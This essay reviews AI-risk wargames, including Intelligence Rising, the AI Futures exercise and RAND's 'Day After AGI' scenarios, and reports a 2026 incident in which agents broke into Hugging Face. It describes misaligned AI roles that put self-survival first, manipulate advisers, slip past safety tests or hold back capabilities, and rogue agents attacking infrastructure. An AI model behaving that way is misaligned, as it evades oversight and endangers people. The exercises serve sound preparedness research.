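Suppose three companies deploy advanced AI, each has an 80 per cent chance of passing its safety check, and a single failure ruins the ending for everyone. If the checks are independent, the chance of a good ending is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for one company. After a few dozen games, players might conclude that having many developers is dangerous, but they could have calculated this from the rules before playing.

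The conclusion may still be right. The argument for independence is that companies have different staff, methods and models, so each deployment could go wrong in its own way. But companies also read the same research, hire each other's engineers and train their models in similar ways, so a common training method may work for all of them or have a hidden flaw that makes them all fail. In the extreme case, one roll would decide the outcome for every company, and the chance would stay at 80 per cent however many companies there were.

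A designer can also choose something in between. Before play, the facilitator secretly tosses a coin to decide whether AI safety is easy or hard in this world. If it is easy, every system passes. If it is hard, each system has a 60 per cent chance of passing. A single company still has an 80 per cent chance of passing overall, but the chance that three companies all pass is 61 per cent.

The other assumption is that one failure is enough to ruin everything. That makes sense if an unsafe system can quickly take control or help someone build a terrible weapon. But if safe systems could contain an unsafe one, it might be enough for one company to pass, and having more developers would make the world safer.

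| Companies deploying AI | Separate checks, any failure ruins the ending | Easy or hard world, any failure ruins the ending | Separate checks, one safe system is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% | Almost 100% |

All four rows give each company the same 80 per cent chance. Whether competition looks disastrous or reassuring depends on the column, which players never choose. A group that wants to learn about competition could instead watch for things the rules don't determine, such as whether companies cut safety research when a competitor catches up.

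Procedures can have the same effect as numbers. In one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons, the Soviet team had written a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency. According to Reid Pauly, whose talk Burns and colleagues summarise, the team never had the chance to give the order themselves. A member of Pauly's audience thought the organisers should have asked the players whether they still wanted to go ahead, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The game may therefore have crossed the nuclear threshold because of how the organisers handled the written order.

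### Making rulings open to challenge

Designers can't remove all assumptions from the rules, but they can publish them. A single page could list the speed of AI progress, the odds of each safety check, whether the checks are independent, and anything the designers chose for drama or teaching. If knowing the odds would make players behave unrealistically, the organisers can wait until the debrief to hand out the page. They should still write it before play, so that nobody can adjust the rules to fit the ending.

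Organisers can change a rule and run the game again. The UK Government describes a war game that FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, commissioned to study a merger with part of General Dynamics. The players couldn't reach a deal and concluded that a different partner would be better. FMC's head, who had spent more than two years discussing the merger, told them to reconsider. They replayed the game several times with different starting assumptions and reached the same conclusion each time, and he eventually accepted it. An employee told him that nobody had criticised the merger earlier because it was his idea.

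For an AI game, the quickest version is to keep the players' decisions and work out the ending under each column of the table, which takes a few minutes. This can't show how the players would have behaved under a different rule. Companies that knew one safe system was enough might have raced harder, for example, and the organisers would need another session to find out.

Players should be able to contest a ruling during the game, within limits. Mouat compares the procedure to a court, where each side has its say and then keeps quiet. If people keep arguing, he recommends that everyone vote with the probability cards, because players may stop believing in the game if a decision is imposed on them. Technical objections deserve particular attention in AI games, because the only person who knows how model weights are stored may be a junior player on the losing team.

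Finally, someone other than the facilitator should record every ruling as it happens. The entry for the FBI raid might look like this:

In turn 1, the FBI tries to take control of the hidden model within a week. The engineer's tip and the company's need for permits count in favour of success. Two arguments count against it. The first is that a judge could block the search, and the second is that agents might not recognise the weights or might be misled by engineers. A stock market crash is left out because it would be a consequence of the raid. The FBI needs a roll of 7 or more (a 58 per cent chance), rolls a 7 and gets the model. The company's player objects that the engineers' deception should count as a separate argument, which would have made the raid fail.

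The game is weak evidence that governments can seize a secret model, because the outcome depended on one disputed point on the dice.

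## Exercises that play out a race to advanced AI

The two best-documented games about a race to advanced AI, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, begin at very different points. Teams in Intelligence Rising start with AI close to what exists today and have several two-year turns to develop much stronger AI. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a company has already built an AI that programs better than people, and superintelligence may be only months away.

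### How a session of Intelligence Rising works

In the Cambridge project's free-form games, facilitators asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the real party had only a 10 per cent chance of doing. Avin and colleagues list more than twenty topics that came up in at least one game, from the poaching of AI researchers to religion. They found it hard to identify patterns because the games differed so much.

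The designers therefore settled on two governments and two technology companies at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. They moved the game online in 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed in-person sessions in 2022.

A typical session has 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Each team has its own ways to win. A government, for example, can win by getting far enough ahead in soft, hard or cyber power. In some outcomes, everybody loses. In each turn the teams negotiate, choose their two policy actions and divide their research effort, and they can keep actions or research secret.

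The facilitator then works out the results. New AI products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can use actions to reduce. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, which the facilitator decides with a die after considering the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference.

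The technology tree has four levels. At the top level, a team can build either an AGI (in this game, an AI that acts on goals) or "comprehensive AI services" (Eric Drexler's term for a large collection of specialised systems that can together do what an AGI could). A team that deploys either has to make the safety roll.

### One game, from treaty to nuclear attack

In one online game, two people played the US government, and one person each played China, Alphabet and Tencent. The facilitator and several players later wrote down what they remembered.

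In the first turn, Alphabet worked on new products and spent some of its budget on hiring researchers. China then used 4 points of soft power to press Alphabet and the United States to share their technology, warning that it would otherwise concentrate on catching up. China's player, who had played before, was also putting large resources into secret actions. China had unlucky dice rolls in the first two turns, but this investment eventually gave it a commanding lead in cyber power.

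Alphabet spent the second turn on products that would rebuild its budget. In the third, it moved researchers to safety work and advertised itself as a responsible company, partly to attract more researchers. The US team had proposed that everyone publish their safety research. The proposal grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from developing more capable AI, and China would do the same with Tencent. Each country sank one of the other's ships near Taiwan during the talks, but both backed down because the agreement depended on peace.

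According to the facilitator, the agreement took six years of game time, though the players' accounts differ on when everyone signed. China's player admits to leaving a hacking ban out of the final draft. The ban would have reduced China's cyber power by one point. The American player had to sign before the turn ended and didn't notice the omission.

The treaty also bound only the companies represented by players. The facilitator pointed out that others, such as OpenAI and Sony, were still improving their models. Alphabet and Tencent used soft power to press them to stop, but some carried on.

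China then came close to winning the game through cyber power. To prevent this, the Americans told Alphabet that they would overlook research on autonomous cyber weapons, even though such research broke the treaty. Alphabet's player went further and began work on AGI. The player reasoned that Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet.

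Alphabet did this openly. Its player had wanted to keep the work secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and it was too late to change the order. The US team had already used both its actions. One of its players had about two minutes to think of a way to stop Alphabet and couldn't come up with one.

China used 3 points of hard power to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California and 7 points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. The US team offered to submit to China. The facilitator gave the offer very poor odds because a populist had just won the presidency, and the roll failed. The United States then attacked China with nuclear weapons. Alphabet, which had only one unit of talent left, rolled for AGI and failed. China still took control of the world through its cyber power. It spent years checking the safety of comprehensive AI services,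 passed the final roll and established a worldwide communist government. The group assumed the rest of the world had survived the nuclear attack more or less unharmed.

The American player took this as a lesson in how quickly a treaty can collapse. But some of the main events depended on what players happened to know or be told. China might not have attacked if Alphabet's player had known how to act in secret. China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The American player also complained that the rules allowed one team to win or everybody to lose, but didn't allow teams to win together. The game offered no reward for cooperation, and the player had cooperated early on out of personal preference.

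### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

The study of 43 games gives a better idea of what recurs. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran these games between September 2020 and July 2024 for university courses, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and others. After each game, the facilitator was meant to fill in a form recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. The three completed forms for 17 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and, in some cases, a report they had written for the client.

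Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had not run any of the games, led the collection of the facilitators' observations. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and asked them to separately list the storylines and behaviours that recurred. The facilitators then worked together to sort the items into groups. Each wrote down their own impressions before hearing the others', but the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most patterns with phrases such as "common" or "in quite a few games" and rarely give counts.

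Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Teams that had played well for hours often discovered in the last turns that a competitor had copied their work. Late in the game, one alliance often led in research while the other led in cyber power, and a single successful theft could erase the research lead. Even when companies and governments pooled their defences, an attack could still succeed on a lucky roll.

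Teams also lied often. They condemned unethical behaviour in public while doing much the same in secret. American companies deceived their government far more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. The people playing China and its technology company often sat at one table and planned their turns together, although nobody had told them to.

The facilitators thought China's ability to take over its companies was an advantage in coordinating the development of safe AI, but this conclusion partly reflects their own rulings. They considered nationalisation acceptable in China but not in the West, so an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Their view of the two countries may be reasonable, but the games can't be used to confirm it.

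Companies spent much of their negotiating time telling governments how important AI safety was, but put most of their research effort into more powerful systems. They turned to safety only when they were close to top-level AI, often while trying to get governments to share the cost. Before a team deployed such a system, the facilitator almost always offered it the choice to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. An apparent exception is China's years of checks in the nuclear game, which came when it had no serious competitor left.

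This result is striking because most of the players knew about AI risk and many worked on it, so if anything they should have been more willing to wait than ordinary executives. But teams usually deployed at the end of the game, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A real company that waited would still exist the following year. Organisers could check how much this matters by not telling players which turn is the last.

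Several teams often reached top-level AI together on the final turn. Each then made its own safety roll, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. The teams commonly finished together because of a public breakthrough, either research that a team had released or an independent discovery that the facilitator had introduced.

The designers set up the game so that governments tended to fall behind, but players could make this worse. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs. Others took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. American teams often used their actions to try to win the next election. When a Republican succeeded a Democrat as president, the new president often abandoned existing agreements, though the damage depended on who was playing the role.

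The facilitators worried most about conflict started by the side that was behind in the race. In a typical case, China and Tencent learned that Alphabet was about to build top-level AI and launched a joint cyberattack to stop or steal it. This sometimes led to conventional war and, in a few games, to the use of nuclear weapons. In around a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. This slowed American companies but generally didn't decide the game.

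A government that expects its rival's AI to dominate the world forever has little to gain from restraint. Players could be fairly sure of that dominance because the rules made the technology decisive. Real leaders would know less about what a new system could do, and they would understand the consequences of a nuclear war much better. In the Cold War games at MIT, which involved more senior people, players rarely used nuclear weapons.

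The facilitators also noticed that building up military forces was less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because everyone can see an army growing, while teams can accumulate cyber power in secret. The same may be true outside the game, although governments can partly monitor each other's hackers. A designer could represent this with an intelligence-gathering action.

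### What helped, and how far to trust it

The better endings almost always involved coordination between states. Coordination worked best when teams recognised the problem early, spent several turns building trust, and then made a treaty with strong inspections. Pausing before anyone reached top-level AI also helped, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may be less realistic. Even in the best cases, the facilitator usually still rolled for safety, so good diplomacy could improve the odds of survival but not guarantee it.

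Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly. In those that did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, after explaining how hard the inspections made it to cheat. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheated. Deals that teams drafted hastily at the end also did badly.

The facilitators concluded from these failures that each side needs an assurance that it can keep its own form of government if the other side builds top-level AI first. Without one, the losing side has a reason to attack even if the leading AI is safe. All three facilitators lived in Britain or the United States and described themselves as committed to Western values, yet they became more accepting of a Chinese victory if such an assurance was in place. They had no solution for how to stop the winner from breaking its promise once nobody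 could resist it.

The project's results are better read as a list of ways a race to advanced AI could go wrong, which people with other views can then examine. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far in saying that the project "validates growing alarm" that competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and interpreted the results. They acknowledge this, and also that they are similar in age, gender and academic background and that their players were mostly young, well educated and well off.

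The study also excludes games that used the most important recent change, a "policy tree" that the designers added in 2023 based on research into governing the most advanced AI. The finding that government teams struggle to invent good regulation therefore comes only from games without the policy tree. Comparing the two versions could show whether players lacked ideas or had them but didn't act in time.

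### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project says it has run its exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise takes about four hours and works with 8 to 14 people. In the version on the *AI 2027* website, the Chinese government has already stolen the weights of the leading American company's model and is running its own copy.

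The organisers start in April 2027 of their story because they consider it the last point at which their prediction is anywhere near robust. They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before a company automates its research, but will consider extreme measures afterwards. Starting there saves the players from spending hours on a slow build-up, but it also means they can't try the policies that might have prevented the theft or the close race.

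*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later session in which the game would start in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles are the US government, China, the leading company's management, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays everyone else and rolls dice when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Each turn lasts around 30 minutes and represents one to three months.

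Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a 2025 session with a dozen participants. Two played the US president and chief of staff, and one represented the whole AI safety movement. Adler played the AI, which got better at everything with each round, including training its successors, at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

In Intelligence Rising, players advance AI by assigning researchers to it. In the AI Futures exercise, AI advances on a fixed schedule unless players take drastic action, such as agreeing to an international pause. This helps in studying how people cope with very fast progress, but the exercise can't show whether progress will be that fast. Someone who doubts the schedule has little reason to accept conclusions that depend on it.

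Before play, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler knew this, and the other players had to work it out. This lets people practise judging an AI whose aims they don't know, which they can't do in Intelligence Rising, where nobody plays the AI. But Adler points out that a person's plans are probably worse than anything a superintelligence would think of. A misaligned AI that loses in the exercise might have won with a better player.

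Secret aims have led to some strange games. In one, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to build much more intelligent successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another, the AI was on the humans' side, but whenever the Western players tried to find out what it could do, it said it was deliberately holding back, and they concluded that it was dangerous. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to give the world a smooth transition.

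Most sessions end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in only some of them. In some sessions, governments are so inattentive that the leading company ends up in control. Every session has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. The AI Futures Project doesn't give numbers for these endings, so we can't tell how common good outcomes are.

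One participant has compared two variants of the exercise. In "Plan A", the US president was much more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect a real president to be, and led an effort to pause development, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, while the American players behaved as the organisers expected, and the AIs won easily.

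The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and was likely to win the race, so in Plan A China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. In the other game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear losing control of AI. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison included only one game of each variant, and one organiser thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. China also had little time, because that game started about nine months before superintelligence.

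The AIs in "Optimal China" gained much of their influence by advising powerful people and exploiting disagreements among them. Human players can't be superhumanly persuasive, so someone has to decide that the AIs' advice works. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. The company tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided, so its safety tests missed the problem.

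During a power struggle inside an American company, the players found that whoever wrote the AI's standing instructions could direct a huge workforce. Later in the exercise, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because a month of their output was now a larger share of what remained.

A reader objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with different instructions and goals, far more than the few factions people could play. Someone involved in the game replied that the largest company's AIs all had essentially the same instructions, and that the top five factions controlled roughly 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to influential people. A few roles may therefore be enough, but that depends on computing power staying this concentrated, which is another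 assumption organisers could change between sessions.

### Games for thirty players or more

Some designers have turned the same subject into a megagame, a role-play exercise with dozens of players in many teams. The Endgame, by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, and the Dutch game Age of Intelligence are for about 30 to 40 people. With more players, these games can include parties that smaller games leave out, and no single person has to represent an entire government or movement.

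The first version of The Endgame had three players each for OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" and "The Public". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by the designer of another such game, calls this misguided because it makes every team follow the same rules and take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. For example, investors can move their money in an afternoon, while a government may need a year to pass a law. If both get one action per turn, the game leaves out a delay that may be central to the problem.

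The same designer had trouble deciding how players should win. If a team can win by itself, its players will try to contain the AI while sabotaging the other human teams. A game with no way to win seems more scientific, but the designer didn't think people would find it satisfying. This is a serious problem for any game about a race, because rules meant to make the game enjoyable can create the competition that the organisers later report as a finding.

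### Whether the same patterns appear in independent games

Some patterns appear in both of the main exercises, but the designs help to produce them.

| Pattern | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | How the design contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and hacking | Very common and often decisive | Cyberattacks in every session | Intelligence Rising has a score for cyber power, and the AI Futures exercise opens with a stolen model |
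| Governments falling behind | In most games | In some sessions | Intelligence Rising adds new problems as AI advances, and AI Futures players have half an hour for up to three months of events |
| War | Often started by the side that is behind | Invasions of Taiwan in some sessions and world war in a few | Both games treat advanced AI as a possible route to dominance |
| Treaties to slow AI | Rare and often broken | A pause succeeded in "Plan A" | Intelligence Rising can let teams cheat in secret, and "Plan A" had a US president determined to pause |

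Different groups designed the two exercises, but both see superintelligence as a serious near-term possibility and misalignment as a potential catastrophe. Both also recruit many players who work on AI or AI policy, and one donor to the Intelligence Rising study also reviewed the text of *AI 2027*. Groups that start from similar beliefs can easily produce similar games, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

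Other games have copied the design directly. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an exercise about farm animals and AI whose organisers first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote their own scenario for it. If AI outpaced everyone's plans in their game too, that result would mostly reflect the rules they had copied.

Exercises with a different purpose provide better evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises about an AI crisis in which international negotiations were too slow and governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. These results support the finding that governments fall behind, and they don't depend on teams trying to win a race. They offer no similar support for the finding that the losing side will start a war.

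Shared beliefs also can't explain everything that players did. In Intelligence Rising, players often cheated on treaties and didn't delay unsafe systems, though people who worry about AI risk might be expected to do the opposite. The victory conditions are a more likely cause. Organisers could test this by running the same scenario with a shared way to win, then with no victory conditions, and counting how many teams still cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own AI role-plays and to see games in other parts of the world. Designers in India or Brazil might not centre the story on a race between Washington and Beijing, and it would be informative if their players still ended up in a race.

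## Exercises that rehearse a government's response to an AI crisis

Race games cover months or years of imagined time. RAND, where rival teams built the two Cold War Games, now also runs a series of much shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", which cover only the meetings where American officials decide what to advise the president. RAND runs the series through its Infinite Potential platform.

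### A meeting of the president's advisers

Most players sit on an imaginary Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A session takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it.

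Each session has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their aims and the options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend to the president how to respond. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and at the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

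The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything they don't mention stays as it is today. This saves time because players already know who governs China and how the power grid works.

This exercise format was in use before it was applied to AI crises. RAND used exercises called "The Day After..." to study nuclear proliferation, and its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later one in which senior security officials and telecommunications executives faced an information-warfare crisis.

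Each scenario in the AI series is meant to be both an acute crisis and a sign of a larger change. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to predict in detail, that the US government will probably develop policy mainly through crises rather than in advance. The exercises are therefore meant to identify what officials could prepare beforehand: answers to the questions their decisions would depend on, capabilities they would want, and plans, which RAND calls playbooks.

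By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers. The sessions averaged about 13 players and totaled more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's later *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

### Robot Insurgency

Four groups played this scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on the United States that targets self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players can consider military action against a state they suspect or shutting down digital systems to contain the damage.

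The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act quickly to stop China from making another move, such as one against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread further. The table extends this reasoning to the possible consequences of blaming the wrong actor.

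| Response | If China attacked | If terrorists attacked | If an AI acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise forces near Taiwan | May deter another move | Alienates a possible partner | Alienates a country whose help is vital |
| Ask China to help lock down networks | Gives the attacker time and information | Helps build a coalition | Helps contain the AI |
| Harden defences and isolate suspect data centres | Helps | Helps | Helps |

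Players called options like those in the last row "no-regret" responses because they make sense whoever is to blame. They added plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

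All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also considered cooperation with China vital, though players worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis.

Two groups of players discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached a consensus. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In two sessions that worked backwards from the crisis, players considered building shutdown switches into robots and other connected products, but this raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some wanted physical switches because a compromised machine might not respond to a command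 sent over the network.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that the players wanted. The government needed a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and trace its origin, but most of the people with the skills to do this were employed by private companies. Players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether anyone could shut down only those. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that worked before the crisis began. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need separate, secure communications to organise any of this.

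The main finding is that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly. The designers made this finding likely by withholding the attacker's identity and asking the players how to deal with the uncertainty. The players' explanation of why identification matters is more informative. Officials can't easily prepare to fight China while asking it for deep cooperation, so it could be worth waiting for better evidence.

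There are also two reasons to be cautious about the lists of capabilities. Players could ask for one capability without giving up another, so they never had to choose between, for example, a channel to Beijing and a backup for the banking system. RAND's notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some items depend on the analysts' interpretation. Giving each group only enough money for three items would show which ones they valued most.

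Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one group, all 11 players were current or former officials, while in another, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Both groups wanted targeted shutdowns, backups and better diplomatic channels. These needs may be obvious to anyone who thinks about such a crisis, or the shared briefing and staff options may have led both groups to them.

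### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. "Uplift" is the extra ability that AI gives someone, here to create a biological threat. In the scenario, an accident releases a virus generated with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

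The players had to decide whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If it mainly helps people who already have the skills and equipment, intelligence agencies can concentrate on a fairly small number of suspects. If it lets many more people make biological weapons, the agencies can't watch them all, and the case for restricting AI models is stronger.

The players also weighed restricting AI models against pursuing particular groups. Restrictions could affect everyone who uses the models, including scientists working on vaccines, and the players saw a conflict between security and scientific and commercial progress. Pursuing particular groups would not affect researchers, but it would work only if the government knew whom to look for.

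The other question was when to threaten or use force. A government that acts as soon as it suspects a weapons programme might attack a country that is only doing medical research, but if it waits for proof, the weapon may exist by then. The accident makes this decision harder, because threats are a poor way to stop a state from causing a pandemic unintentionally.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, meaning systems that detect an unusual disease before it spreads widely. They also wanted ways to monitor who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

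Players probably put surveillance first partly because, like the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency, it is useful whatever people believe about AI. It would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack. The scenario also favoured it, since the virus had already escaped. Players who had learned of a weapons programme a month before the accident might have put intelligence first. RAND could test this by giving some groups that version.

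### Rival programmes and lost jobs

Two Moonshots is about who develops AGI first. Six groups learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build it within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support. Officials had to decide whether to believe the company, which, unlike the one in the imagined 2029 game, had not hidden its model from Washington.

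*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI development or slow down China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and saw opportunities to share sensitive or even classified data with them.

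Much of this disagreement was about facts. Two people who want the same future can recommend opposite policies if one expects the lead to last for decades and the other for six months. An exercise can reveal the disagreement, but it can't determine how long a lead would last, which the players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly.

Other scenarios are about the economy and society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, which used the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

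The games provide some evidence of which government tools the players expected to fail, but they can't show how likely profound economic disruption from AI is, because their scenarios assumed it. They also involve people who wouldn't be at a security meeting, such as employers, who may know about layoffs before the labour department does.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) considers what such organisations could do when governments are too slow. Insurers and large customers could demand evidence of safety before doing business with an AI company. Employers and unions could plan retraining, and community organisations could provide reliable information. Smaller companies that use AI could at least keep a list of where they use it and name an executive who is responsible. These proposals come from interviews and earlier research as well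 as five RAND exercises.

### What one meeting leaves out

All four Robot Insurgency groups said they needed China's cooperation, but nobody played China, as someone does in race games. A Chinese official might have asked how Washington knew that the agents weren't an American weapon, or refused to help until American data centres shut down. RAND could add this role with little effort by having one person in another room play the Chinese government and answer a message from the committee between turns.

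Nobody plays the rogue AI either. Players wanted to understand its motives and communicate with it, but the scenario gave them no way to find out whether they could.

The players' decisions don't affect what happens in the game, because the designers write both turns in advance. A group that prepares for war with China in the first turn learns a week later that it blamed the wrong party, but it doesn't have to deal with China's alarm at those preparations. A group that recommends a national shutdown doesn't have to deal with hospitals losing power. Players asked for estimates of the economic damage their emergency measures would cause, but the exercise couldn't provide them.

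The American perspective also limits the conclusions. The committee members may disagree, but they all advise the same president. A European government facing the same attack might first have to persuade an American company to share any information, much as governments depended on the developer in RAND's European exercises.

The designers argue that a short exercise with no preparation can reach many kinds of people and be repeated often. They want a wide range of participants because nobody yet knows which expertise an AGI crisis will require. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". This supports using the format to find missing plans, since a group can discover in two hours that nobody knows how to shut down a fleet of delivery robots. The format doesn't help much in judging whether a plan would work once other parties had responded.

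Smith and colleagues plan to strengthen the method by rerunning the scenario with changes. Future players may be able to trace the attack quickly, have better-protected infrastructure, or receive a draft playbook to criticise. If groups that know who attacked still can't agree on a response, faster attribution will look less important than it did in the first four runs.

### Exercises run by governments

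The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and essential services, has used exercises for a narrower purpose. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two sessions on how companies and governments should work together after an AI security incident.

CISA's first AI tabletop exercise, in June 2024, lasted four hours and involved dozens of AI experts as well as cyber defence agencies from other countries, according to SC Magazine's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*. Participants practised sharing information about an incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA then drafted a playbook and used the second exercise to test it with AI companies and organisations that were adding AI to critical infrastructure. Microsoft and the AI company Scale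 AI hosted the two exercises, which CISA says helped refine the playbook.

CISA published the final version of its playbook in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, what protections apply to the information they share, and what the agency will do after receiving a report. CISA urged its partners to build the playbook into their own procedures and send feedback.

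This is a more concrete result than a list of things officials wish they had. CISA's exercise also included real companies, whereas RAND's committee members can only guess what a company would agree to. But companies that volunteer for an exercise about sharing information are probably more willing to share it than other companies. A harder test would give one company a strong reason to withhold information, such as a share sale planned for the following week.

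CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a longer exercise, which took a full day in spring 2025. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. People from government, business and universities took part and did some of the work in smaller groups. A full day gives participants more time to question the scenario but is harder to fit into a minister's diary.

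*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the attacker is unknown. People who have practised only with a Chinese attacker may be too quick to blame China in a real crisis, so it would be useful to give the same group both scenarios.

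### The same decisions in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the lawmakers' exercise. Robot Insurgency had placed its rogue agents in late 2025 or early 2026, so its designers were only a few months early in expecting AI agents to attack outside systems without human orders. The real incident was far smaller, and its agents came from one known company. METR published its account of the agents' behaviour in August, while the imaginary committee had to give its second recommendation after a week. This difference supports the players' request for faster analysis, and METR's account suggests that skilled outside investigators could provide some of it.

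Players had wanted the government and AI companies to arrange their cooperation before a crisis. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August the White House was working with companies on confidential safety measures, while lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". CISA's playbook had been public for more than a year and a half by then. Those lawmakers evidently still didn't think the government had an adequate plan, though the playbook covers much less than a national AI strategy would.

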